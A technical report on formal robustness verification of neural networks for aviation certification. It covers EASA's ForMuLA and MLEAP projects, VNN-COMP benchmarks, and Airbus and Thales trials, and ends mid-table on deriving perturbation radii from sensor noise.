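Seven tools settled every problem. The benchmark is now too easy to show which of the best tools is better, and an applicant with a network of this size can expect definite answers about similar properties. The best tool in the same competition settled 38 of 60 problems on a set of image classifiers chosen for difficulty.

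The results for CORA and SobolBox illustrate why a two-step method helps. CORA encloses the network's possible outputs in a geometric shape. It proved all 45 true properties but returned no counterexamples. SobolBox treats the network as a black box and searches for violations near its extreme outputs. It found all 17 counterexamples, so none of them was especially hard to find. SobolBox also reported one proof, but this would not count as a certificate because the developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound.

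The 62 problems mix robustness, monotonicity and if-then properties, and some apply the same property to more than one network. Their perturbations also range from mild to very large, so the 73% figure does not measure how robust the estimator is. A refutation at a 40% perturbation may not matter if the sensor is accurate to 2%, but one at 5% could be serious.

If the test point, tolerance and set of changing inputs stay the same, a proof for a 40% perturbation also covers every smaller one, and a counterexample at 5% is still a counterexample at 40%. A developer can therefore find the largest provable percentage by binary search, which takes at most six conclusive runs for whole percentages from 5 to 40.

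The competition results also give a reason not to rely on a single tool. NeuralSAT and nnenum made no errors on the bearing benchmark, but across the regular track the organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. A late bug in Agate's output code made its 17 counterexamples for the bearing networks invalid. Vibecheck, which came second overall, is the product of two months' work with an AI coding assistant. An authority would want to know how the developers of any of these tools had established that its proofs were correct.

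Agreement among eight tools makes an error in the 45 proofs unlikely, though several of the tools use related techniques. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs of their positive answers. A much simpler program could then check each proof, and an applicant would have less need to justify the complex tool that found it.

Rounding is a smaller concern here. The organisers check each counterexample by running the network in a fixed software environment. They use a separate category for counterexamples that meet the output condition only to within 10⁻⁴, because another implementation might give a different result. If the output is in hours, this margin is about a third of a second, too small to matter for bearing maintenance.

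### What the evidence could count towards

According to EASA's summary, formal methods can assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for key objectives in the concept paper. Stability proofs apply to objective LM-12 but not LM-11. If-then properties and monotonicity are evidence of intended behaviour because both express what engineers expect of a worn bearing.

The project's sponsors describe the strength of this conclusion differently. One goal Cofer lists is to propose formal methods as "anticipated means of compliance" for objectives, with validation by EASA. EASA's announcement says the project identified some formal approaches as "efficient means of compliance". According to EASA's summary, however, the report recommends no specific methods or tools and is meant to motivate opportunities "from a theoretical perspective". The last description is the safest for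 an applicant to rely on. The report shows that EASA took part in the work and considers the approach worthwhile, but does not commit the agency to accepting a particular proof.

EASA published the final Issue 2 eleven months after the ForMuLA report, but it still did not name formal methods under the stability objectives, which were the project's stated focus.

The choice of use case also limits the conclusion. Cofer suggests starting certification with two kinds of network. The first has low criticality (DAL D), and black-box testing against requirements might be enough for it. The second is simple, with a few well-defined sensor inputs, and Cofer thinks it could support functions up to DAL A if the developer justified the absence of unintended behaviour. The justifications Cofer lists include formal methods, mathematical reasoning and extremely dense datasets. EASA was much more cautious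 and initially excluded DAL A and B.

The bearing estimator only partly fits Cofer's second group, because its inputs are sensor values with known limits but number in the hundreds. When it only supports maintenance on the ground, the consequences of an error may be mild enough for ordinary tests to suffice. The trial therefore demonstrated proofs on a function that may not need them. Applying such proofs to a more critical function would require a stronger argument for relying on test points.

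Scale is the main technical limit EASA acknowledges. It says the tools need further development and calls for research on models with many inputs. The 2026 competition includes a Collins Aerospace benchmark with 1.2 million inputs, about 1,500 times as many as the largest bearing network. The benchmark's six problems have a combined time limit of six hours, the same as the 62 bearing problems combined. EASA passed the ForMuLA results on to its larger MLEAP project, which had to consider speech, drones and camera images as well as small sensor networks.

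## The MLEAP project's assessment of robustness methods for EASA

The larger project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1,457,400 of EU funding, according to EASA's factsheet *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*. It aimed to find concrete ways to meet the learning assurance objectives in EASA's concept paper. In slides for *MLEAP Stakeholders Day #2* (2023), EASA put means of compliance for generalisation and robustness first among its three main challenges, and planned to use MLEAP to address them.

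The MLEAP consortium consisted of Airbus Protect (a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus), LNE (the French national metrology and testing laboratory) and Numalis (a small software company in Montpellier). The final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the consortium's and do not bind the agency. One of the project's three tasks dealt with robustness, and its main objectives were LM-02 and LM-11 to LM-13 (EASA, 2024).

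Numalis, one of the MLEAP partners, presented the results of the robustness task. The company sells Saimple, a tool that analyses neural networks by abstract interpretation, and describes itself as editor of the ISO/IEC 24029 series. Its editorial role helps to explain why MLEAP's definitions and survey of methods follow the standard closely. As a vendor, it could also benefit commercially if regulators encouraged formal analysis. The consortium discloses both roles.

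### Matching the terms of EASA and ISO/IEC

The consortium compared EASA's concept paper, the two reports that EASA wrote with Daedalean, and ISO/IEC's standards. It found that ISO/IEC's "robustness" covers two properties that EASA treats separately, stability and robustness. It concluded that the vocabularies don't contradict each other and developers can use them together.

| Term used by EASA or in the Daedalean reports | ISO/IEC counterpart, according to MLEAP |
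|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm | None |
| Stability and robustness of the trained model | Robustness before deployment |
| Stability and robustness of the inference model | Robustness after deployment |
| Bias | None |
| Variance | Stability and sensitivity |
| Explainability | Relevance |
| Reachability | Reachability |

The consortium equates the stability property in ISO/IEC 24029 with EASA's stability of the trained model, which is the most useful match for certificates. An applicant could therefore argue that a certificate prepared under the standard is evidence for LM-12.

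Variance corresponds less closely to ISO/IEC's stability. It measures how much the output at one input changes when a developer trains on different datasets, while stability concerns changes to the input of a single trained network. If training always produced the two-input network from the first section, the variance would be zero, but the network's label would still flip within a radius of 0.6.

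The consortium also replaces the standard's word "domain" with "ODD". This makes the stability criterion much more demanding, because it has to hold within an ODD, whereas the standard's domain can be a small ball around one test image. Most of the project's own proofs don't meet this stricter criterion because they start from individual test images. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues acknowledge in the executive summary, *MLEAP*, that tools can currently verify mostly local properties, but argue that validation can still be meaningful if developers define the properties well.

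The sources differ on what happens when engineers convert a network for aircraft hardware. The second Daedalean report treats the converted network as a new model that has to go through every verification step. EASA's concept paper and ISO/IEC treat it as derived from a model that the developer has already verified, and ask whether its properties have survived. Under the Daedalean approach, a developer would have to repeat every robustness proof. (Readers who compare the documents should note that MLEAP numbers the inference-model objectives IMP-08 and IMP-09, where the final Issue 2 has IMP-09 and IMP-10.)

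### Empirical, statistical and formal methods

The consortium compared the three kinds of method described in ISO/IEC 24029-1. In a statistical assessment, the evaluator measures a network's performance on a reference dataset, then on datasets with expected changes such as noise or fog. The evaluator judges the network robust if the drop in performance is small enough. Galibert and colleagues rate the three kinds as follows.

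| Subject | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the learning algorithm | Unsuitable | Suitable | Unsuitable |
| Stability of the trained or inference model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Robustness in corner cases | Possible for specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible alongside statistics |
| Relevance | Expert judgement | Unsuitable | Suitable alongside expert judgement |
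| Reachability | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Suitable |
| Scaling up | Needs human intervention | Possible by sampling | Possible locally |

Formal methods are therefore not the only option for assessing stability. The consortium did not test empirical methods, which need a working system and a panel of experts.

The consortium also graded ten formal tools, drawing on their documentation and its own general knowledge. It gave only Saimple the top grade for the stability of inference models, and it considered Saimple and PyRAT the best at handling networks with several dozen million parameters. These grades are only a rough guide. For example, the consortium listed nnenum as not applicable to stability, yet nnenum settled every problem in the 2026 bearing benchmark, including those on robustness.

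### Crater images

The most detailed figures come from a space example, a small convolutional network that decides whether greyscale images from the Rosetta mission contain craters, so that a lander can avoid them. The consortium ran a modified version of ERAN, an academic tool based on abstract interpretation, on 1,312 validation images.

The first test allowed every pixel to change at once. When each pixel could change by up to one grey level (a radius of 1/255), the tool proved that the label was stable for 1,129 images (86%) using shapes called zonotopes and for 1,212 (92%) using more precise polytopes. With changes of up to two grey levels, the totals fell to 72 (5%) and 157 (12%).

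The consortium suggests that the proofs may have failed because of real counterexamples, poor training, or bounds that are too loose. Loose bounds explain at least part of the result, because at two grey levels the polytopes proved robustness for at least 85 images on which the zonotopes failed.

The consortium then modelled two defects that could affect the camera in space. Gamma radiation leaves bright streaks, so the tool allowed changes only to pixels along a straight line. Reflections in the lens produce halos, which the consortium modelled as a disc and a surrounding ring. The table shows the share of images with a proof of stability.

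| Defect | Intensity | All images | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | 15 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Radiation | 95 | 90.1% | 96.7% | 80.3% |
| Radiation | 155 | 75.8% | 90.4% | 54.1% |
| Radiation | 255 | 50.3% | 67.5% | 24.6% |
| Halo | 1 | 83.6% | 97.4% | 63.0% |
| Halo | 5 | 59.9% | 87.0% | 19.3% |
| Halo | 10 | 33.4% | 45.4% | 15.4% |

At an intensity of 255, the pixels on the line can take any value from black to white. The tool still proved half the images stable, compared with 12% when every pixel could change by two levels. A one-pixel-wide line across a 32 by 32 image covers only about 32 of its 1,024 pixels, so the number of affected inputs mattered more here than the size of the change.

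A realistic perturbation can therefore be easier to certify than a small ball, but the proof is narrower. A certificate for a streak in one place doesn't cover a streak elsewhere, and the ODD allows any number of streaks anywhere in the image.

The gap between the classes would matter in a safety case, because missing a crater is more dangerous than seeing one that isn't there. However, the table numbers the classes 1 and 2, while the training experiments number them 0 and 1, so it is unclear which class contains the craters. The percentages also correspond to 1,228 images, not 1,312, and the consortium doesn't explain the difference.

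The consortium also used this network to test LM-11, the stability of the learning algorithm. Accuracy swung by up to 20% as the consortium gradually removed training images. One sharp drop occurred when it removed images that mostly showed craters from directly above. Accuracy recovered once the consortium had also removed images taken at about 30 degrees, which restored the balance between the two views.

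### Dents in aircraft skin

The aviation example closest to current practice is automated visual inspection, in which a network detects damage in photographs of an aircraft. The consortium used Saimple to analyse a version of the object detector YOLOv5 with more than 21 million parameters. It changed only the pixels on and around each detection. This area was 10% to 20% larger than a typical detection box, which measured 40 to 50 pixels a side.

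To speed up the analysis, the consortium had to replace the network's smooth activation function, SiLU, with the simpler LeakyReLU. On a small test set, this raised average precision for one class of dent from 52% to 80% but lowered it for the other from 67% to 15%. A developer who changes a network to make it easier to verify may therefore end up verifying a network that performs worse.

The sample contained 48 random test images with 105 detections, of which 61 were correct. All detections, including the 44 wrong ones, remained stable under a change of about one level per pixel.

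The bounds were still informative, because detections with a low objectness score (the network's estimate that a box contains an object) had much wider output ranges. In one image, the score of a confident detection could vary only between 0.9296 and 0.9297, and that of a doubtful one between 0.4477 and 0.4616. An engineer could use these ranges to decide which detections to examine first.

Each run took about 30 minutes. For larger perturbations, the bounds became too loose to be meaningful. The consortium therefore showed that a tool can process a detector of this size, but only for perturbations close to the smallest that an 8-bit camera can record.

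For LM-13, the project went back to the original SiLU network and measured its performance on 522 images with increasing blur, noise and brightness. Performance dropped sharply in most of these tests. The proofs and the adverse-condition tests concern two different networks, so an applicant would have to repeat one of the two before combining them into one argument.

### Collision avoidance

The consortium got its most complete results on the smallest networks. These were the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, which choose one of five turn advisories from a few quantities such as distance, angle and speed. The consortium used nnenum to check ten properties, each covering a stated range of inputs. It proved seven for all the networks concerned and found counterexamples to the other three, including 35 for one of them.

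The consortium calls this reachability analysis, but each counterexample it reports is a single input with the resulting outputs, so it concerns one decision, not a sequence of manoeuvres. In this respect, the properties resemble the if-then properties of the bearing study.

Two of the consortium's conclusions about ACAS Xu are too strong. The consortium considers LM-12 almost automatically satisfied because the networks are piecewise linear, but the two-input network is also piecewise linear and still changes its label near the chosen point. The consortium also reasons that edge and corner cases need no separate tests if the whole ODD has been proved safe. That is true, but three properties failed, so the whole ODD was not proved safe.

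nnenum has a practical drawback as well. After finding a counterexample, it doesn't separate the safe part of the input range from the unsafe part. The consortium notes that engineers would need this information to decide when a backup system should take over.

### What the consortium recommends

The final report published by EASA suggests that statistical methods could address LM-11, although retraining large networks many times may take too much computing time. For one speech-recognition network, the consortium estimated that a single training run on its server would take 2,000 days. The report suggests that formal methods could address LM-12. For LM-13, it suggests statistical methods, or empirical ones for dangerous scenarios that only an expert would think of.

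The consortium's division is almost the reverse of the one in Issue 2 of the concept paper, where EASA calls formal methods promising under LM-13 and doesn't mention them under LM-12. The consortium's division fits its results better, since its proofs worked for small, precisely defined changes and it explored blur and brightness by testing.

The recommendation for LM-12 depends on the type of model. Formal methods can cover the complete ODD for networks with few inputs and point out specific vulnerabilities in networks with many. Language models are harder still, because researchers have not yet properly defined local robustness for them. The consortium applied Saimple to a speech recogniser, which it describes as a world first. The words it examined in one recording stayed in the transcript at every noise level it tried, but the consortium ran out of computing power before finding the level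 at which they would change.

The consortium places stability checks after training, during verification of the learning process. It recommends finding the largest stable range for every perturbation listed in the ODD. The results can also lead developers to recheck their data. In a medical example, several of the heartbeat recordings on which the model was unstable under small changes had wrong labels.

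The most important limit is that meaningful proofs require perturbations that are precisely specified and "do not affect every input dimension simultaneously". This is a problem for LM-12, because EASA's example of an expected perturbation there is sensor noise, which normally affects every pixel. The crater results suggest that, at least for that network and tool, proofs against such noise are possible at one grey level but mostly not at two. The recommendations set no minimum radius and no share of test images that must pass.

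### What EASA has taken up

When EASA announced the final report, it said that the project's first findings had already enriched Issue 2. The final report came out in May 2024, two months after Issue 2, so its recommendation on LM-12 was too late to be included.

EASA also said it intended to use the final findings to support its rulemaking on AI and its work in WG-114, the group that is writing ED-324. EASA's public descriptions of NPA 2025-07 and the proposed Issue 3 don't show whether it has adopted the advice to use formal methods for LM-12.

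## Local proofs on aircraft loads, reaction wheels and runway images

Aerospace companies have also tried robustness proofs outside EASA's projects. Airbus tested networks that predict stress in an aircraft's structure and networks that process runway images, and Thales tested networks that classify faults in satellites. The Airbus studies give certification as a reason for using proofs, but none of the papers reports an approval.

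### Stress in an aircraft structure

Maintenance programmes for aircraft structures often assume that every aircraft in a fleet has been used equally hard. Simulations could estimate the stress each aircraft has sustained, but they are too slow for routine use. A surrogate network is a faster substitute. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) tested prototypes with two hidden layers of 165 ReLU neurons that turn 216 load values into 81 stress values.

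The property lets every input vary independently by 5% of its value. The tolerance for each output i depends on the size of the predicted stress:

|fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1 if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10, and ≤ 0.05·|fᵢ(x)| otherwise.

A test point counts as stable only if all 81 outputs stay within tolerance. The numbers reflect safety requirements from the structure experts developing the maintenance system, which is a better basis than the bearing-life benchmark had. However, the paper doesn't relate the 5% to the accuracy of any load measurement.

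Oddly, the tolerance drops from 1 at a predicted stress of 10 to about 0.5 just above that, and returns to 1 only at a stress of 20. Most counterexamples had stresses above 10, and this drop may be one reason.

Using 5% for both inputs and outputs is also so strict that a perfectly accurate network would fail the property wherever loads partly cancel. For example, if a stress equals the difference between two loads of 100 and 60, raising the first by 5% and lowering the second by 5% increases the stress from 40 to 48, a change of 20%. Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that looser limits are worth investigating.

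### Attacks first, proofs second

Before this study, Airbus had checked stability by sampling inputs at random around each point, which was slow and could not prove anything. The new procedure takes 1,000 test points through up to three methods and leaves the slowest until last:

1. An attack changes the inputs in small steps, always in the direction that pushes an output fastest towards its limit. If it succeeds for any output, the point is unstable.
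2. For the remaining points, a method called CROWN encloses each output between two linear functions of the inputs. If these bounds stay within tolerance, the point is stable.
3. A mixed-integer solver settles whatever is left. A single query covers all 81 outputs by asking whether at least one can leave its permitted range.

The table compares two networks that differ in their number of epochs, or passes through the training data.

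| Training | Refuted by attack | Proved by CROWN | Proved by solver | Time for all three steps | Time for solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 442 | 554 | 4 | 16.6 s | 267 s |
| 500 epochs | 448 | 529 | 23 | 320 s | 1,091 s |

The procedure settled every point, and the solver found no counterexample that the attack had missed. The attack alone could not have shown this, because an attack can fail even when a counterexample exists. Ducoffe and colleagues expect that more stable networks may need stronger attacks.

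Most of the time saved on the 500-epoch network came from using the solver only on difficult points. The last 23 points still took the solver 307 of the 320 seconds. Without the attack, CROWN and the solver together took 827 seconds because the solver had to find the counterexamples itself.

About 44% of the points were unstable in both networks, so longer training did not help. Ordinary training rewards accuracy at the training points but does not directly constrain the outputs around them. In a talk later that year, *Robustness Verification*, Ducoffe (2024) described attempts to correct this with certified training, which computes bounds on the outputs over the whole 5% range and penalises the network when those bounds exceed the tolerance. This reduced the success rate of attacks by 5–10% for models that each predict one of five troublesome outputs.

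The proofs cover the neighbourhoods of 1,000 points in a 216-dimensional space, and the paper acknowledges that they don't establish global robustness. If the points are a random sample of loads in service, the 2-epoch network is stable on 53% to 59% of those loads, with 95% confidence. The proofs also don't show whether the predicted stresses are correct.

### Faults in spacecraft reaction wheels

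A reaction wheel is a motor-driven disk that turns a satellite by changing its own spin. Its bearings wear, and nobody can repair it in orbit. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) verified part of a system that detects this wear early. The work came from Thales and KTH, a Swedish university. The work concerns a space system and is not a precedent for aviation approval.

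According to a footnote in the paper, local robustness is also called "stability", for example in ED-324/ARP6983. The public slides on that draft don't define the word. If the footnote is right, the draft uses it much as EASA does in objective LM-12, and a local certificate addresses a property named in the draft.

The system receives measurements of spin rate and friction over time. Conventional software estimates how friction changes and summarises the changes in two histograms. Two small networks, one for each of two fault types, then classify the histograms as showing no fault or a fault at one of three levels of urgency.

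Domain experts helped choose six perturbations: three kinds of random noise, a slow drift like a degrading sensor's, a change in the scale of the whole signal, and missing data. The researchers tested signal-to-noise ratios down to 20 decibels for scaling and 35 for the others, which correspond to amplitude changes of 10% and about 1.8%. At lower ratios, the classifier always failed. The strengths therefore served to find the classifier's breaking point and did not come from a sensor or mission requirement.

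Verification tools could not analyse the conventional software, so the team approximated its effect. They perturbed each recording ten times, computed the ten histograms, and noted the lowest and highest value in every bin. They then used the solver Marabou to try to prove that any histogram within these limits would receive the original class.

The result is a proof about the network but not about the original perturbation. If the ten runs are independent, an eleventh has up to a 2 in 11 chance (18%) of falling outside the limits in any given bin, since it is as likely as any other run to be the highest or the lowest. The limits may also be too wide, because they can include histograms that no perturbed recording could produce. Longuet and colleagues acknowledge both problems but found that the limits changed little after ten runs.

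They plot the share of certified recordings for each class and perturbation strength instead of giving one overall figure. The networks were most robust to uniform noise, less robust to Gaussian noise and least robust to Poisson noise. Under strong Poisson noise, the share of cases where the method could not rule out a missed fault reached 100%. Drift made little difference, and removing up to half of the data had little effect on most classes.

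Scaling the signal by more than 2% badly affected the classification, mostly by changing the level of urgency the network assigned. The network's fault detection was quite robust to scaling. A developer who treats every change of label as equally serious would miss this distinction, which matters a great deal to the people who act on the warning.

For one fault type, the team also found conditions under which the network provably gives a particular answer, whatever recording the histogram came from. For the lowest level of urgency, for instance, each bin must lie within set limits and a weighted sum of the bins must lie between 1.32 and 1.83. Of the known histograms for that class, 11% do not meet these conditions. Software on the satellite could check the conditions for each new histogram, whereas certificates around old recordings may not cover a new one. The team found no such conditions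 for the middle level of urgency or for the other fault type.

### Objects near a taxiing aircraft

Airbus recorded video on 400 flights for a project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing that ended in 2020. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh et al., 2024) uses these recordings to test a prototype that labels an image as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. The images are greyscale, 32 by 32 pixels, and the network has about 8,000 ReLU neurons. The network classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, and the team from Airbus and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tried to certify its robustness only on those 1,145.

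With pixel values from 0 to 1, the three perturbations are as follows:

- Noise changes each pixel independently by up to ε.
- Brightness adds the same number b to every pixel, with |b| ≤ β.
- Contrast multiplies each pixel's distance from an average grey of 0.2585 by a factor c, with |c − 1| ≤ γ.

Changes in brightness and contrast each depend on one number, b and c respectively, while noise depends on 1,024. The researchers added a first layer to the network that computes the altered image from b or c, so an ordinary verification tool could treat that number as the uncertain input.

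This also allowed them to combine brightness with noise, because the two are added. They could not combine contrast with noise this way, because multiplying an unknown pixel by an unknown factor is not linear, and most verification tools require linear operations.

| Perturbation | Size | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
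| Contrast | 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Noise | 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

The brightness and noise results cover the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within 80 hours. The network was least robust to noise. Only 235 of these images (21%) have a proof at a noise radius of 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, compared with 98% for brightness shifts of up to 0.1. Adding those brightness shifts to the noise reduced the number of proofs to 194.

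Any network was bound to do worst on noise when the perturbations were of equal size. A noise ball of radius 0.05 contains every brightness shift of up to 0.05, so a proof of robustness to the noise also covers those shifts. The size of the gap is more informative. Most images withstood a brightness shift of 0.5, but noise a tenth as large produced counterexamples for at least 30% of them.

The results for the largest brightness changes need some caution because the formula doesn't cap pixel values at 1 (white). A pixel of 0.8 can become 1.3, where a camera would record 1. An overexposed photograph is therefore not in the perturbation set, and a proof for a brightness increase of 0.5 doesn't cover glare.

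The noise results may understate how much noise the network can tolerate in the original images. The researchers shrank each image from 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it. If they did this by averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, the averaging would reduce independent random noise by a factor of seven, so noise of 0.05 at the network's input would correspond to much stronger noise in the original image.

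Elboher and colleagues chose evenly spaced perturbation sizes to find out where the classifier fails, and did not derive them from a camera or an operational design domain. They consider lighting the most important perturbation because outdoor lighting is unpredictable, whereas engineers can measure and filter some camera noise. They therefore find it reassuring that the network copes better with changes in brightness and contrast. Their argument gives a reason to care about lighting, but it doesn't establish how large a change the network must withstand.

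The grids also let the team skip about 60% of the queries. As in the bearing benchmark, a result at one size determines the results at some others, so the team only had to trace the border between proofs and counterexamples.

### Runway detection on approach

A landing system has to locate the runway as well as recognise it. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) studied a small network, from Airbus and the French research centre ONERA, that draws a box around the runway. They measured its accuracy by overlap, which is the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A detection is stable if the overlap stays at 0.5 or more under every allowed change.

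The method first computes the range in which each edge of the predicted box can lie, then finds the worst overlap that these ranges permit. At a noise radius of 0.0004, calculating that overlap with simple interval arithmetic proved 25% of detections stable, while calculating it exactly proved 97.2%. The table gives the shares proved with the exact calculation.

| Perturbation | Smallest size listed | Middle size | Largest size listed |
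|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 97.2% at 0.0004 | 75.0% at 0.0006 | 27.8% at 0.0008 |
| Brightness | 94.4% at 0.004 | 86.1% at 0.006 | 66.7% at 0.008 |
| Contrast | 82.5% at 0.01 | 58.8% at 0.02 | 38.1% at 0.03 |

The sample was tiny: 40 synthetic images of one airport in clear weather. (The noise and brightness percentages actually correspond to 36 images, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

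Noise again gave the worst results, and the radii are extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even a radius of 0.0008 is only a fifth of one grey level, so these proofs cover hardly any change that an 8-bit camera could record. *Introducing DECOMON* (Ducoffe, 2025), a talk on Airbus's verification software, mentions that if the noise follows a known random distribution, certificates with at least 99.99% confidence can cover radii around 1.8 or 3.5 times as large as worst-case proofs do. Even the larger increase would leave the noise radii in the table below one grey level.

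The detector became unstable when the aircraft was too far from the runway, at least partly because the same pixel error reduces the overlap more when the box is small. The correct boxes covered between 70 and 706 pixels. If every edge of a 14 by 5 pixel box moves inwards by one pixel, the overlap falls to 36/70, or 0.51, which is almost a failure. The same error on a 40 by 18 pixel box leaves an overlap of 0.84.

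Cohen and colleagues therefore set no requirement for the distance from which detection should be stable or the overlap it should achieve. They say that experts consider the perturbations plausible, but they give no source for the perturbation sizes.

They also considered a complete system in which a second network finds the runway's corners in an image cropped around the box. Kouvaros and others had earlier verified a network of this kind. Every test case could be proved for noise of up to 0.0002 in the first stage but only 0.00000001 in the second, so Cohen and colleagues used the smaller figure for the whole system. They call this combination naive. It doesn't account for noise that shifts the box, because this also changes the crop, and a noise ball around the original crop doesn't contain the new one.

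### Work on landing and taxiing since 2025

The most direct recent test covers camera movement, which the earlier studies did not. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) verifies a network that helps the pilot decide whether to continue the approach by indicating whether the runway is visible. The researchers work for the air-taxi developer Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence.

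As a camera turns or moves, the value of each pixel follows a curve. The method bounds this curve above and below with straight segments, and uses a limit on how fast the curve can change to guarantee that the bounds also hold between the sampled positions. A verification tool then checks whether any image within the bounds changes the network's answer. When the camera changes position, the calculation assumes that the scene is flat, which is reasonable for a runway but not for the buildings and hills around it.

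The method certified 16% of the test images for movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. The remaining images may still be stable. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the same method certified 76% of images when the camera turned sideways by up to 1°, and none at 10°.

Durand and colleagues chose a function of low criticality, in line with current FAA and EASA advice, but they don't derive the 10 cm or the 1° from an aircraft's motion. An aircraft approaching at 65 metres per second covers 10 cm in about 1.5 milliseconds, so with a camera that takes 30 frames a second, the next frame would already fall outside the certified set. The researchers trained the network without a robustness objective and see robust training as the next step.

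*From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) also considers changes in brightness and contrast. It verifies networks that locate key points on a parked aeroplane to estimate its position relative to a camera. Its contrast formula keeps pixel values within the permitted range, so no pixel becomes brighter than white. The specification covers all the key points together, which makes sense because several small errors can distort the estimated position even if each would be acceptable alone.

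Another approach varies the aircraft's position instead of altering an image directly. In a taxiing benchmark that Ladner and colleagues include in the 2026 verification competition, one network generates a camera image and a second uses it to steer. The inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers representing the surroundings. With only four inputs, a tool can cover whole ranges of positions, which would be impossible pixel by pixel. But the proof applies only to images that the first network can generate, and a real camera may record images that it cannot.

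Verification still lags behind the larger networks that developers now want to use for landing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, a 2026 paper on a vision transformer that locates points on the runway, states that formal analysis cannot be applied directly to a neural network and that, in practice, assurance often consists of testing on data kept out of training. The trials above show that the first claim does not hold for small networks, but transformers remain hard to verify. For this reason, the designers of one benchmark in the 2026 competition, which uses two vision transformers that classify images, kept both networks small. They have no more than 76,000 parameters and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

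Some researchers use statistical guarantees instead. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) adds a margin to each predicted runway box. Conformal prediction uses a separate set of labelled images to choose the margin, so that the enlarged box contains the runway with a stated probability. This works for detectors of any size and accounts for errors that a stability proof ignores, such as a box that is consistently misplaced. However, the probability is an average over images like those in the labelled set, so the guarantee does not cover a particular landing approach or the most damaging change to one image.

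## Which perturbations and radii the documents ask for

Neither the public part of ISO/IEC 24029-2 nor the aviation guidance published so far sets a radius that a robustness certificate must reach. ISO/IEC and EASA name conditions that vary in service, such as sensor noise, lighting and weather, but the applicant must choose and justify the size of each perturbation.

The standard contains two perturbation sizes, both in examples. One is the 5-degree rotation. The other is in the introduction, where ISO/IEC asks whether a network's label changes if the value of one arbitrary pixel changes. The example doesn't limit how much that value can change, so the size of the perturbation is the number of pixels affected.

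All the other numbers come from trials, and the people who ran or proposed a trial usually picked them. For example, Collins Aerospace proposed the bearing problems and their perturbation sizes in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

| Document or trial | Perturbation | Norm or parameter | Size | Who sets it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
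| ISO/IEC, introduction | One pixel changes | Number of pixels | 1, by any amount | Developer | Example |
| ISO/IEC, clause 5.1 | Rotation | Angle | 5° | Developer | Example |
| ISO/IEC, clause 5.1 | Noise, lighting, reflections, weather, pollution | None | None | Developer | Examples |
| EASA, LM-12 and IMP-09 | Sensor noise | None | None | Applicant | Objective for stability, with noise as an example |
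| EASA, LM-13 and IMP-10 | Snow, fog | None | None | Applicant | Objective for robustness, with weather as an example |
| FAA, sensitivity | Any change to the input | None | None | Applicant, in agreement with the FAA | Requirement written for each project |
| MLEAP crater images | Noise on every pixel | Max norm | 1 and 2 grey levels | Consortium | Trial |
| Bearing life | Errors in 2 to 16 readings | Percentage | 5% to 40% | Collins Aerospace | Trial |
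| Aircraft loads | Errors in all 216 loads | Percentage of each value | 5% | Airbus structure experts | Trial |
| Longuet and colleagues | Noise, drift, scaling | Signal-to-noise ratio | Down to 20 dB for scaling, 35 dB for the rest | Researchers | Trial |
| Elboher and colleagues | Noise, brightness, contrast | Max norm for noise, one number for each of the others | Noise 0.05 and 0.1, brightness 0.1 and 0.5, contrast 0.1 to 0.9 | Researchers | Trial |
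| Cohen and colleagues | Noise, brightness, contrast | Max norm for noise, one number for each of the others | Up to 0.002, 0.02 and 0.1 | Researchers | Trial |
| Camera movement on approach | Shift and rotation | Distance and angle | 10 cm and 1° | Researchers | Trial |

The finding is certain for Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, but the paywalled clauses of ISO/IEC 24029-2 or the final text of ED-324 could contain a number.

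ISO/IEC and EASA don't prescribe a norm either. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) uses the customary max norm but notes that it is hard to define formally when two inputs are similar, for example whether an image and a cropped copy of it should count as similar. An applicant therefore has to justify the shape of the perturbation set as well as its size.

### Deriving a radius from sensor noise

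Sensor noise is the easiest perturbation to turn into a radius, because camera makers measure it. If a one-megapixel greyscale camera has normally distributed noise that is independent between pixels, with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, an engineer might start with a radius of three standard deviations, or 6/255, because 99.7% of readings fall within it.

But an image is inside a max-norm ball only if every one of its pixels is within the radius. With a million pixels, about 2,700 will be outside on average. The probability that none is outside is

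0.9973^1,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹¹⁷⁴,

so the ball almost never contains a real noisy image. The table shows what happens as the radius grows (ignoring the rounding of pixel values to whole grey levels).

| Radius in standard deviations | Radius in grey levels | Average number of pixels outside | Share of noisy images inside the ball |
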